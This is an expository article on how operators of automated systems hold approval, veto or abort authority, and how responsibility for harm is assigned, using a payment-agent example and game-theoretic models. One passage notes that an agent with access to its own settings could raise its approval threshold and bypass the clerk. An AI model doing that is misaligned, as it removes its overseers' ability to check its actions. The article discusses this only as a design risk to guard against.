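# Approval, veto and abort authority and the responsibility of operators

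## Three ways to give an operator authority over a machine

Many automated systems work under an operator, a person who oversees the system while it runs. Pilots oversee autopilots, soldiers oversee armed drones, and office staff oversee software that moves money. An organisation can give an operator three kinds of authority. Under approval authority, the machine may not act until the operator says yes. Under veto authority, the machine announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless the operator objects. Under abort authority, the machine acts on its own, and the operator can only stop an action that has already begun. The choice affects how much harm the operator can prevent, and therefore how fair it is to hold the operator responsible when the machine goes wrong.

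The three kinds of authority differ in what happens if the operator does not respond. Under approval authority, the machine does not act. Under veto authority, it acts once the time for objecting, the veto window, runs out. Under abort authority, the action is already under way and runs to its end. This default is a better guide to the operator's authority than the appearance of the controls. Two screens may both show "Approve" and "Reject" buttons, but if one system goes ahead with the action after half an hour without a response, its operator has only a veto.

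### A clerk and a thousand invoices

Suppose a company uses a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to pay 1,000 supplier invoices a day. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's bank account and orders the transfer. Ten of the invoices are wrong. A supplier may have billed twice for one delivery, or a fraudster may have sent a copy of a real invoice with a new account number. One clerk oversees the agent.

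The company can set up the clerk's job in any of the three ways. With approval authority, each payment waits in a queue until the clerk approves it. With veto authority, the agent lists each payment on the clerk's screen and sends the money 30 minutes later unless the clerk objects. With abort authority, the agent pays at once, and the clerk can only try to recall the money. A recall is a weak form of abort because it needs another bank's help and may come after the recipient has moved the money.

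A clerk who does not respond may have checked the invoice and found nothing wrong, may be on the telephone, or may never have seen the entry. The agent cannot distinguish these cases, so what happens to the invoice depends on the default. Under approval, honest suppliers wait for their money and the company may owe late fees. Under veto or abort, the agent pays honest suppliers on time but also pays fraudulent invoices. Approval is therefore the cautious choice only where doing nothing is harmless for a while, as it usually is with an invoice. A car that waited for the driver's consent before an emergency stop would be more dangerous than one that braked by itself.

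### The ten-level scale

The best-known scheme for classifying ways to give an operator authority over a machine comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and no robot could do the work alone, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between a person at the surface and a computer.

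The original table of levels ran to three pages. Writers now usually cite a short version, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The middle column below closely follows their wording, and the right-hand column adds what happens by default if the operator does not respond.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator stays silent |
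|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the human takes all decisions and actions | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens (approval authority) |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | The action goes ahead when the time runs out (veto authority) |
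| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The action has happened, and the operator hears of it |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The action has happened, and the operator does not hear of it |
| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer decides to | The action has happened, and the operator may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The action happens without the operator |

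Approval authority sits at level 5, veto authority at level 6, and action followed by notice at level 7. At the first five levels, nothing happens unless the operator acts, but the levels differ in how much of the thinking and doing falls to the operator. At level 2 the operator picks from a full set of options, while at level 5 the operator only answers yes or no to a single proposal. Level 5 is also the first at which the machine carries out the action. The FAA, the United States aviation regulator, printed the ten levels in its 2003 human factors design standard. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard advises designers to let automation go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative. Read literally, this limits automation to level 4.

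The scale has no level for abort authority. From level 7 upwards it describes what the operator learns about an action, and it never mentions a control for stopping one. A clerk who is notified of every payment is at level 7 whether or not the clerk can recall them. To have abort authority, the clerk would also need a working stop control, a payment that takes long enough to interrupt, and notice before it is complete. Engineers of the period knew such controls well. An experimental remote arm at the same MIT laboratory had a stop button that froze all motion until the operator signalled it to continue or return to standby.

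Some later scales fill the gap. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle*, the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski wanted to determine how independent each function of a spacecraft's flight management software should be. They divided the work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and gave each its own eight-level scale. At level 3 of the acting scale, the computer waits for human approval. Levels 4 and 5 give the human a limited time to veto, which the programmers fix in advance at level 4 and which varies with the situation at level 5. At levels 6 and 7, the computer executes automatically and the human can override it afterwards. Only level 8 excludes the human altogether. Separate scales for each kind of work also suit the payments example, since an agent may gather and match invoices without human help and still need approval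 before it pays.

The FAA's list of levels contains no stop control, although a separate rule in the same standard calls for manual override. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the research on supervisory control into five levels for weapons. At the first, which Sharkey considers the ideal, a human deliberates about a target before any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program chooses a target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, a human has a limited time to veto the program's choice, and at the fifth, the program attacks on its own. None of the five covers a missile that its crew can still divert in flight. Anyone who reads in a specification that a system works at "level 7", or at the top of some other scale, should therefore check separately whether the operator can stop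 it.

### The aviation names

In aviation, these arrangements are called management by consent and management by exception. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study of how automation affects flight crews, describes a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation, in which the pilot has nothing to attend to or manage. Both arrangements lie towards the autonomous end.

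Under management by consent, the automation works by itself towards goals that the pilots have given it, but it needs their consent before each new phase of flight or before certain critical procedures. Billings's example is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot takes an enabling action. Billings knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. If neither pilot does anything, the A320 stays at its altitude, so this is approval authority. Each approval covers more than the clerk's does, because once a pilot consents to a descent, the automation makes the many small adjustments without further consent.

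Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the mission requires and does it unless the pilot intervenes. The flight management systems of the time could already conduct a whole flight this way, following their programmed instructions until the pilots entered a change. Pilots did this fairly often, most often during descent, when air traffic control altered a cleared route.

Billings's definition of management by exception is wider than veto authority. It requires no announcement before an action and no fixed time for objecting, so it covers both the operator who has a veto window and the operator who can only interrupt. "Consent" can also be used broadly. Billings remarked that even yaw damping, the automatic correction of an aircraft's side-to-side swing, could be called management by consent in older aircraft, because the pilots could switch it off. Judged by what happens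 when the operator is silent, however, this is a power to stop the damper rather than to approve it, because a running damper keeps running while the pilots do nothing.

### Responsibility, and the difference between a right and an ability

A system's level of automation does not determine who is responsible for its mistakes. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the engineer David Kaber has discussed this as one of the criticisms of such scales. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings, and an operator can be responsible in one sense but not another.

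Causal responsibility concerns what caused an outcome. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the forger, the matching software and the clerk who approved it all contributed to the loss. Causing something takes neither knowledge nor intention, so a machine or a typing error can be a cause too. It is harder to say whether an omission is a cause. A clerk who lets the 30 minutes run out has done nothing, but an objection would have stopped the payment.

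Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame, and it usually requires more than having helped cause an outcome. It also depends on what the person knew or should have known, and whether they had a fair chance to do otherwise. A clerk who approves a forgery that no careful person would have spotted helps cause the loss but does not deserve blame for it.

Legal responsibility is a consequence that a statute, a contract or a court imposes on a person or an organisation, such as a duty to pay compensation or a fine. It often, but not always, follows fault. Many legal systems hold employers liable for mistakes their staff make at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer may have to bear a loss for which neither it nor the employee is to blame.

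Writers on automation often don't say which kind of responsibility they mean. The FAA's standard says that the user is ultimately responsible for the task, and Billings says much the same about the pilot's responsibility for completing the flight safely. Both probably mean a duty that comes with the job. Because the user is responsible and automation can fail, the FAA's standard requires designers to keep the user in command. This reasoning doesn't support an employer who takes command away from the user but leaves the user responsible.

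Billings saw the same problem in aircraft whose computers limit what a pilot can do. Pilots of the A320 could not exceed certain bank angles in normal flight without turning off parts of the flight control system. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 also had protective limits, but its pilots could override them by pushing harder on the controls. Billings argued that designers who choose hard limits put themselves in ultimate command in place of the pilots. If command carries responsibility, some of that responsibility should move to the designers too.

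Formal command may still give an operator little control in practice. A right to stop an action is a permission granted by a procedure, a contract or the software itself. Preventive ability is a real chance of stopping the action, which requires the operator to notice it, recognise that it is wrong, and reach a working control before the harm is done. A person can also have the ability without the right, like an office worker who could unplug the payment server but has no authority to touch it.

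Automation can weaken an operator's ability to intervene even when the operator keeps the right to do so. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants whose designers had automated the routine work and left the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. People who only monitor a process lose the skill they need to take it over, and they have to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Billings added that even capable, motivated pilots get tired and lose concentration when they have little to do during a flight. Giving them something to approve was one remedy, but Billings warned that the consent had to be informed and that more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

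The clerk's rights over the 1,000 payments are easy to write down, but the clerk's ability to stop a wrong payment depends on the chance of spotting the wrong invoice and acting on it in time. Even an hour's lunch can change that ability. Under approval, the queue waits, although its length may tempt the clerk to click through it after lunch. Under veto, every payment that the agent announces in the first half-hour goes out before the clerk is back to object. Under abort, all of that hour's payments have gone out, and a fraudster whose invoice was among the first has had most of an hour to empty the account.

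## Describing an arrangement precisely enough to judge it

Whether the clerk can stop a bad payment depends on details that the words "approval", "veto" and "abort" leave out, such as how long the clerk has to act and what the screen shows. An organisation can record these details on a short form, one for each kind of action the system takes. The left-hand column below lists the form's questions, and the other columns show how the company might answer them for its payment agent.

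| Question | Approval | Veto | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions and resources does the form cover? | Supplier payments of up to $10,000 from the operating account | The same | The same |
| Who starts an action? | The agent prepares the payment and the clerk releases it | The agent announces the payment and a timer releases it | The agent pays |
| What happens if the operator does not respond? | The payment waits | The payment goes out | The payment stands |
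| How long does the operator have? | No fixed limit, but late fees start on the due date | 30 minutes from the announcement | No time beforehand; afterwards, until the recipient moves the money |
| What does the operator see, and when? | The invoice, amount and account number, before payment | The same details, from the announcement onwards | A notice with the same details, after payment |
| Can anyone undo the action? | Only by a recall, which needs the other bank's help | The same, once the window has closed | The same |
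| Who can overrule the operator? | The finance director can release a payment that the clerk refused | The finance director can lift the clerk's objection | The finance director can withdraw the clerk's recall request |
| Who can change these rules while the system runs? | The finance director can exempt small payments from approval | The finance director can shorten the window | The finance director can switch the agent to approval |

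Names, like buttons, can mislead people about what happens when an operator does nothing. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, including a mode called "human-approved execution". In this mode, a boat acts when the operator approves or when a visible countdown runs out, so the mode counts as a veto on the form.

The time allowed for an answer means little unless we also know how many other actions need the operator's attention. If the 1,000 payments arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, about 62 are inside their 30-minute windows at any moment, and the clerk has an average of 29 seconds for each.

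The last question matters because someone who can change the rules can take the operator's authority away. In adaptive automation, where work shifts between human and machine during operation, part of this power is control over when the automation takes over. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this "invocation authority". *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) treats authority to modify the collaboration as separate from authority to start tasks, divide them up or carry them out. On the naval boats, the designers allow for critical tasks that nobody can switch to autonomous mode during a mission. The payments company needs a similar lock if its agent has access to its own settings, because an agent that could raise the limit below which payments need no approval could bypass the clerk entirely.

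### Why a level number is not enough

On the ten-level scale, a clerk with a veto is at level 6 whether the window for objecting lasts 30 minutes or three seconds, whether the screen shows the whole invoice or only its reference number, and whether or not the finance director can lift an objection. The level specifies that the system goes ahead if the clerk doesn't object, but it leaves out most of the other details needed to judge the arrangement.

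A single number also treats the system as one block, although most systems do several kinds of work. In the same 2000 paper that gave the short version of the scale, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided this work into four functions:

- **Information acquisition** is gathering and filtering data. The payment agent collects invoices and reads the amounts and account numbers.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean. The agent compares each invoice with the order and with earlier bills from the same supplier.
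- **Decision and action selection** is choosing what to do. The agent decides to pay, hold or query the invoice.
- **Action implementation** is carrying out the choice. The agent sends the transfer.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree, as on the NASA scales. For example, a clerk could read and check every invoice by hand, while software pays those the clerk marks as correct.

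Approval can be a weak check when the clerk who approves the transfer relies on the agent for the first two functions, because the clerk sees only what the agent has gathered and concluded. If the agent copies a fraudster's account number from a forged invoice and displays it next to the supplier's name, the clerk has no sign that anything is wrong. The company could also show the account number from the supplier's last payment, so that the clerk could compare the two. The form should therefore record where the information on the screen comes from.

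Van Tuijn and colleagues found some support for mixing degrees of automation. They built one interface in which the operator selects tasks and another in which the boats act on their own. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of rising urgency, and neither interface was clearly better throughout. The researchers then combined the two into a version in which the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself and ranks possible actions, but asks for approval before safety-critical ones. After two more experts evaluated this version, the researchers concluded that the best degree of automation varied from one step to the next. Four experts are too few to show that operators would perform better with the mixture.

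### Authority over tasks and authority over resources

The amount of harm a machine can do also depends on what it controls. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compares the relationship between operator and machine to that between supervisor and subordinate. A supervisor can give a subordinate more autonomy by assigning a broader task (such as "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" instead of detailed instructions for booking a flight), by requiring fewer checks, or by handing over more resources. An assistant who may commit $5,000 of the company's money has more autonomy than one who must refer every decision above $100.

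Miller describes seven degrees of authority that a supervisor can delegate. With "full" authority, the subordinate acts without reporting back, and with "inform" authority, it acts and reports. With "override" authority, it acts unless the supervisor steps in. "Approval" means it must wait for consent to its plan. "Recommend" means it proposes a plan but the supervisor decides who carries it out, and "monitor" means it only comments on the supervisor's work. With "none", the supervisor delegates nothing.

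Miller's "override" covers both veto and abort authority, because the waiting period before the subordinate acts is optional. Miller also warns that an intervention may come too late or make the system unstable. Anyone who sees "override" in a specification should therefore ask whether there is a waiting period and how long it lasts.

One mission can combine several of these degrees. In Miller's example, a drone has to take off, fly to a target and photograph it. The automation might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight and only recommend how to take the photograph. The degree can also depend on which equipment the automation would use. It might use its own company's drone freely but need permission for one that belongs to the battalion. A fixed policy can limit the automation's authority, for example by requiring a human to approve every release of a weapon.

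For the payment agent, the company could allow transfers of up to $500 without approval, require approval for larger ones and block access to the reserve account. No single level describes that arrangement. The limits need to cover totals as well as single payments, since a fraudster who knows about the $500 threshold can send 20 invoices for $499 each.

### The dispute over levels of automation

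Many researchers wanted levels to predict how people would perform as well as to describe systems. If each level had known effects on operators, a designer could choose one and forecast the result. The best-known forecast is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload as long as it works, but make performance worse when it fails, because operators have lost track of what is happening. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report that they found this pattern when they pooled 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

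David Kaber wants to keep levels of automation and make them more precise. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had already defined levels by how human and computer divide four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Kaber (2019) argues in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that each level should come with a description of its likely effects on performance, workload and awareness, in both normal and abnormal conditions. Kaber's worked example is the car industry's scale of driving automation. EE World reports that, at level 3 of that scale, Kaber would give drivers a larger part in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system.

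Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent two decades studying automation in realistic process-control simulators, doubt that more detail will help. Kaber defends keeping levels of automation partly because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to offer. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictions is not handy, and that critics can reject a theory without having a replacement.

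Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection is that only four of the 18 pooled studies used participants other than students. They compared these four with their own experiment on nuclear plant operators. More automation went with better routine performance in one of the five studies and worse performance in another, and it made no consistent difference in the remaining three. They accept that levels of automation may predict performance in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

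They also doubt that anyone can assign levels reliably in complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning describe six realistic scenarios in a nuclear plant simulator, which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified by level of automation. The researchers tried to confirm these classifications from records of how often, and for how long, automatic devices and operators had acted. Different reasonable formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. This result counts most heavily against giving a whole plant a single level, since it is much easier to establish whether one valve waits for consent.

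Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the FAA on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Several airlines abandoned these levels because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

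An experiment with licensed nuclear crews sharpened the disagreement. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested how crews worked with increasingly automated operating procedures. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on how crews handled failures did not appear.

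Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through the procedures kept working, and the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

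The objection about the valve is the most important one for anyone who oversees an automated system. The payments clerk has to catch the agent's mistakes, and an experiment in which the software never failed cannot show how well people do that. Wickens and colleagues agree that few studies have tested experts in realistic settings, and they consider the question open. A designer therefore has little basis for predicting the clerk's performance from a level number, and would learn more by putting known bad invoices in the queue and counting how many the clerk stops.

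Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues focus more on whether levels help designers at all. Their alternative, as Kaber summarizes it, is co-active design, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. For the payment agent, a designer would go through each step and list what the clerk and the agent need from each other. For example, the agent may need to tell the clerk that a supplier's account number has changed, and the clerk may need to tell the agent that a supplier has gone out of business. The designer can work out the screen's features directly from these needs, but not from a level number.

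Such an analysis requires knowing what the machine can do and how the work will flow, which designers may not know at the start of a project. Kaber therefore recommends the original levels for early concepts and co-active design for detailed design, testing and operation. Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the ten-level scale, was less hopeful about any formal method. EE World quotes his view that a science of dividing work between humans and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

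### Levels based on the user's role

Developers of AI agents have nevertheless begun to use levels again. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from how capable an agent is. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Closest kind of authority |
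|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Direct the work and approve actions that the agent suggests | Approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share the tasks and take over at any time | Abort, with shared control |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes | Abort, by pausing |
| 4 | Approver | Approve consequential actions and help when the agent is stuck | Approval, for some actions only |
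| 5 | Observer | Read the activity logs and switch the agent off | Abort, all or nothing |

Describing the user's role shows more clearly than a number what the person is there to do. But the levels do not match the three kinds of authority. Approval appears at both level 1 and level 4, and no role corresponds to a timed veto. At level 4, the user's protection depends on which actions count as consequential, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find this hard to judge. They also warn that users who lose interest may approve actions without thinking. At level 5, the clerk could stop a fraudulent payment only by shutting down the agent, which would also stop every legitimate payment in progress.

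Details can also be lost when other people adopt the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same five levels but describes the level 5 user as able only to monitor, omitting the emergency off-switch. Role names can also cause confusion when scales are compared. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the five levels beside an older scale based on the AI's role, where "consultant" means the AI at level 2. On the newer scale, it means the user at level 3.

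Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular set of tools and environment, and a change to either could invalidate it. To find an agent's level, testers would start with no human help and add more until the agent completed its tasks well enough. This test would measure how much help the agent needs, not how much harm its user can prevent. An agent that pays all 1,000 invoices without help, including the ten wrong ones, might pass at level 5 if the testers counted only completed payments.

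## Modelling the arrangement as a game to see who could have prevented the harm

A company can plant bad invoices in the queue to measure how often a clerk stops them. After a forged invoice has gone through, the company may also want to know whether the clerk could have stopped that payment. Logicians can work this out from a description of the arrangement. They treat it as a game, draw every course the game could take, and check whether anyone had a sure way to prevent the harm at some point on the course it did take. The company's form already contains most of the information needed for this, such as who starts an action and what happens if the operator does not respond.

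### Working backwards from the endings

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) start from the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao interpret this strictly, to mean that at some point the person had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. Such a person has counterfactual responsibility for the outcome.

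Their example is the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President first decides whether to authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. The decision tree has two decision points, or nodes, and three endings. If the President declines, there is no launch. If the President agrees, the game moves to the officers' node. There is a launch if both officers turn their keys and no launch otherwise.

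The next step is to find the nodes from which each player can force a given outcome. These nodes form the player's winning set for that outcome, and the way to find them is backward induction, which starts at the endings and works towards the beginning:

1. Put every ending with that outcome into the set.
2. Add a decision node if the player has an action there that leads into the set whatever the other players do. If the player has no say at a node, add it only if every branch leads into the set.
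3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.

The first officer's winning set for the outcome "no launch" includes both endings without a launch. It also includes the officers' node, because the first officer can prevent the launch by not turning the key, whatever the other officer does. Both of the President's options therefore lead into the set, so the President's node belongs to it too. This means the first officer can force "no launch" from the start. For the outcome "launch", the officer's winning set contains only the launch itself, because the other officer can always refuse.

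A player is responsible for an ending if the path to it passed through a node from which that player could have forced the opposite ending. After a launch, the President and both officers are all responsible, because any one of them could have prevented it. Suppose an enemy has attacked and the President fails to authorise a counter-strike. No one person could have forced a launch, because it required all three people. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the missing counter-strike. Naumov and Tao call such an ending a responsibility gap.

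A person can be counterfactually responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was struck by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. The driver is counterfactually responsible for the collision, because driving on would have avoided it, and the lorry driver is not. Yet few people would blame someone for braking at a yellow light. Frankfurt's principle makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for moral responsibility, but not sufficient. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) adds that Frankfurt's own article contains cases in which the principle seems to fail.

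### Trees for the payment agent

Suppose a forged invoice arrives while the clerk is at the desk, and the clerk knows it is forged. Under approval, the agent either proposes the payment or doesn't, and the clerk then approves it or doesn't. Under veto, the agent either announces the payment or doesn't, and the clerk then objects or lets the 30 minutes run out. The two game trees have the same structure. In each, the clerk can let the payment through or stop it, and the arrangements differ only in which of these moves requires pressing a button.

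The winning sets are therefore the same. The clerk can force "unpaid" from the start, and so can the agent, by never submitting the invoice. If the forged invoice is paid, both are responsible under either arrangement. The model covers only what the clerk could do, so it cannot show whether real clerks are more likely to stop a payment when not responding blocks it.

Approval and veto can lead to different results when the clerk may be away. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) adds a player called Nature, which makes the moves that depend on chance. A sure strategy must work whatever those moves are. In the tree below, chance determines whether the clerk is at the desk, and only one ending differs between approval and veto.

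```
Does the agent put the forged invoice forward?
  No  -> unpaid
  Yes -> Is the clerk at the desk? (chance)
           No  -> under approval: unpaid
                  under veto:     paid
           Yes -> Does the clerk stop the payment?
                    Yes -> unpaid
                    No  -> paid
```

Under approval, the forged invoice is paid only if the clerk approves it. An absent clerk blocks the payment by not answering, and a clerk at the desk can refuse it. A clerk who refuses whenever present therefore reaches "unpaid" on both branches of the chance node, so the clerk can force that outcome from the start. Under veto, the branch where the clerk is away leads straight to "paid", so the clerk can be sure of stopping the payment only when at the desk.

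This result depends on who controls the clerk's absence. If a fire alarm empties the office, the absence is a chance move. If the clerk leaves early during the 30 minutes, it is the clerk's move, and the clerk is responsible because staying and objecting would have stopped the payment. If the finance director sends the clerk to a meeting without arranging cover, it is the director's move.

Under abort authority, the agent pays at once and the clerk receives a notice. The clerk then requests a recall or ignores the notice. If the clerk requests a recall, chance determines whether the other bank returns the money in time. Because the recall can fail, the clerk cannot guarantee a good outcome, so the clerk's node is not in the winning set. Under the definition, the clerk therefore bears no responsibility, even if 99 recalls in 100 succeed and the clerk read the notice and did nothing. This result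 would change if the company held each payment in its own account for an hour and a cancellation in that hour always worked.

The table shows which players had a sure way to prevent the loss from a forged invoice.

| Arrangement | Clerk at the desk | Clerk away |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Clerk and agent | The loss cannot happen |
| Veto | Clerk and agent | Agent only |
| Abort by recall | Agent only | Agent only |

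If players are responsible only when they could certainly have prevented the harm, a clerk who ignored a recall that nearly always works is not responsible. That is hard to accept, and some researchers have dropped the certainty requirement. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns more responsibility to a player with an 80% chance of stopping the harm than to one with a 40% chance. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, offer a logic that combines strategies with probability.

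Harm can also come from a payment that is never made. Suppose the agent overlooks an honest invoice from the company's electricity supplier that is due today. Under approval or veto, the clerk can only block what the agent proposes. At the first node the clerk can force "unpaid" but not "paid", and so is not responsible if the agent never proposes the payment. The agent is not responsible either, because the clerk might have refused it. This is the same gap in responsibility as in the case of the missing counter-strike. An operator who can only block has no counterfactual responsibility for a machine's failure to act.

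### Gaps, dictators and shared responsibility

Naumov and Tao proved that an arrangement has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path from the start to an ending passes through a node with a dictator. A player is a dictator at a node if the player can force either outcome from there. Different paths may have different dictators, because earlier moves can determine who gets the deciding power.

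One direction is simple. Whatever happened, the dictator on that path could have forced the opposite, so the dictator is responsible.

For the other direction, take any path in an arrangement without gaps and find the first node from which some player can force some outcome. Suppose Ann can force a yes there. If she could not also force a no, the game could continue to a yes through nodes from which nobody can force a no. Ann can't by assumption, and the others can't as long as Ann can force a yes. Since there are no gaps, someone is responsible for that yes, so someone must have been able to force a no before Ann's node. But Ann's node was the first from which anyone could force anything, so she must be able to force both outcomes.

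The approval tree is not an elected dictatorship, because when the agent proposes nothing, the path contains only the first node, and nobody can force a payment from there. The theorem therefore implies that there must be a gap, which here is the outcome where the electricity bill is overlooked. The company could close the gap by letting the clerk enter payments by hand. The clerk could then pay or refuse any invoice whatever the agent did, and would be a dictator from the start.

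A manager who delegates a decision can still be responsible for the outcome. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question personally or leave it to the majority vote of a three-person committee. No committee member can force the result alone, but the dean could have forced either answer, and so is responsible even for what the committee decides. A finance director who is free to settle a payment personally but hands it to software is responsible in the same way.

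The theorem requires that players know all earlier moves and that there are only two outcomes. With a third outcome, such as holding an invoice for further enquiry, an arrangement can have neither gaps nor a dictator. In the theorem, a gap is any ending, good or bad, for which no player is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov consider only harmful endings. If a forged payment is the only harm that counts, approval has no gap, because every such payment goes through the clerk.

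More than one player can also be responsible for the same ending. In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao study this diffusion of responsibility in arrangements where players take turns and know all earlier moves. They prove that an arrangement without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and that if there are only two players, one must be a dictator from the start.

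This means that a clerk and a payment agent can avoid sharing responsibility in every case only if one of them controls the decision completely and the other has no influence. Under approval, both have influence, and both are responsible if the forged payment is made. Naumov and Tao describe the same structure in colonial Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut, where the assembly passed bills and the English king could veto them. Whenever a bill became law, both were responsible, because either could have stopped it.

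The converse of the theorem is false, because a dictator can share responsibility. In the paper's model of the United States Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can enact a bill by overriding the President's veto, or reject it at the start. If Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

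Researchers disagree about whether shared responsibility is a defect. Naumov and Tao warn of a "circle of blame", in which each party blames another. Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a design goal. Their "peer k-oversight" requires at least k players to be responsible for every harmful ending. With k = 2, a rogue or faulty player cannot cause the harm alone, because another player has a sure way to stop it. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control over the decisions achieves peer k-oversight, then some division among exactly k players does too, and they give a fast procedure for finding one.

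Both views can be right about the same office. Two clerks who must each approve a payment give the company two chances to catch a forgery, but each may also check less carefully because of the other. The theorems describe what the clerks are able to do, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

All of these results change if software cannot bear responsibility. With the agent removed from the table above, responsibility is never shared. The clerk alone is responsible for a forged payment under approval, and nobody is responsible under veto with an absent clerk or in any case under abort. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If the company answers for the agent's moves, it takes the agent's place in the table and shares responsibility with the clerk, as the agent did.

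### What the clerk knew

So far the clerk has known which invoice was forged. Naumov and Tao use the drawing of straws to show why this knowledge matters. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that they look alike, and Bob picks one. If Bob loses, he could have won by taking the other straw. But he had no way of knowing which straw to take, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for guessing wrong.

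*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by allowing only uniform strategies, in which a player does the same thing in all situations that look the same to that player. Bob may plan to take the left straw or the right one, but not whichever one wins.

Naumov and Tao build a similar condition into the winning sets. A node now counts as winning only if a single action works from every node that the player cannot tell apart from it, or if every available action leads to success. In the second case, the player does not need to know which action is right. Bob has no winning node before the straw is drawn, so he is not responsible for losing.

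Now suppose that the clerk has approval authority but cannot tell the forgery from an honest invoice. If the harm is "the company pays a forged invoice", the clerk can still be sure of preventing it by refusing every invoice. The clerk knows this strategy and is therefore responsible. But on a typical day that strategy would also leave 990 honest invoices unpaid.

If the harm is instead "the company pays a forged invoice or fails to pay an honest one", the clerk is not responsible, because no single action avoids this harm for both kinds of invoice. Approving leads to it if the invoice is forged, and refusing leads to it if the invoice is honest.

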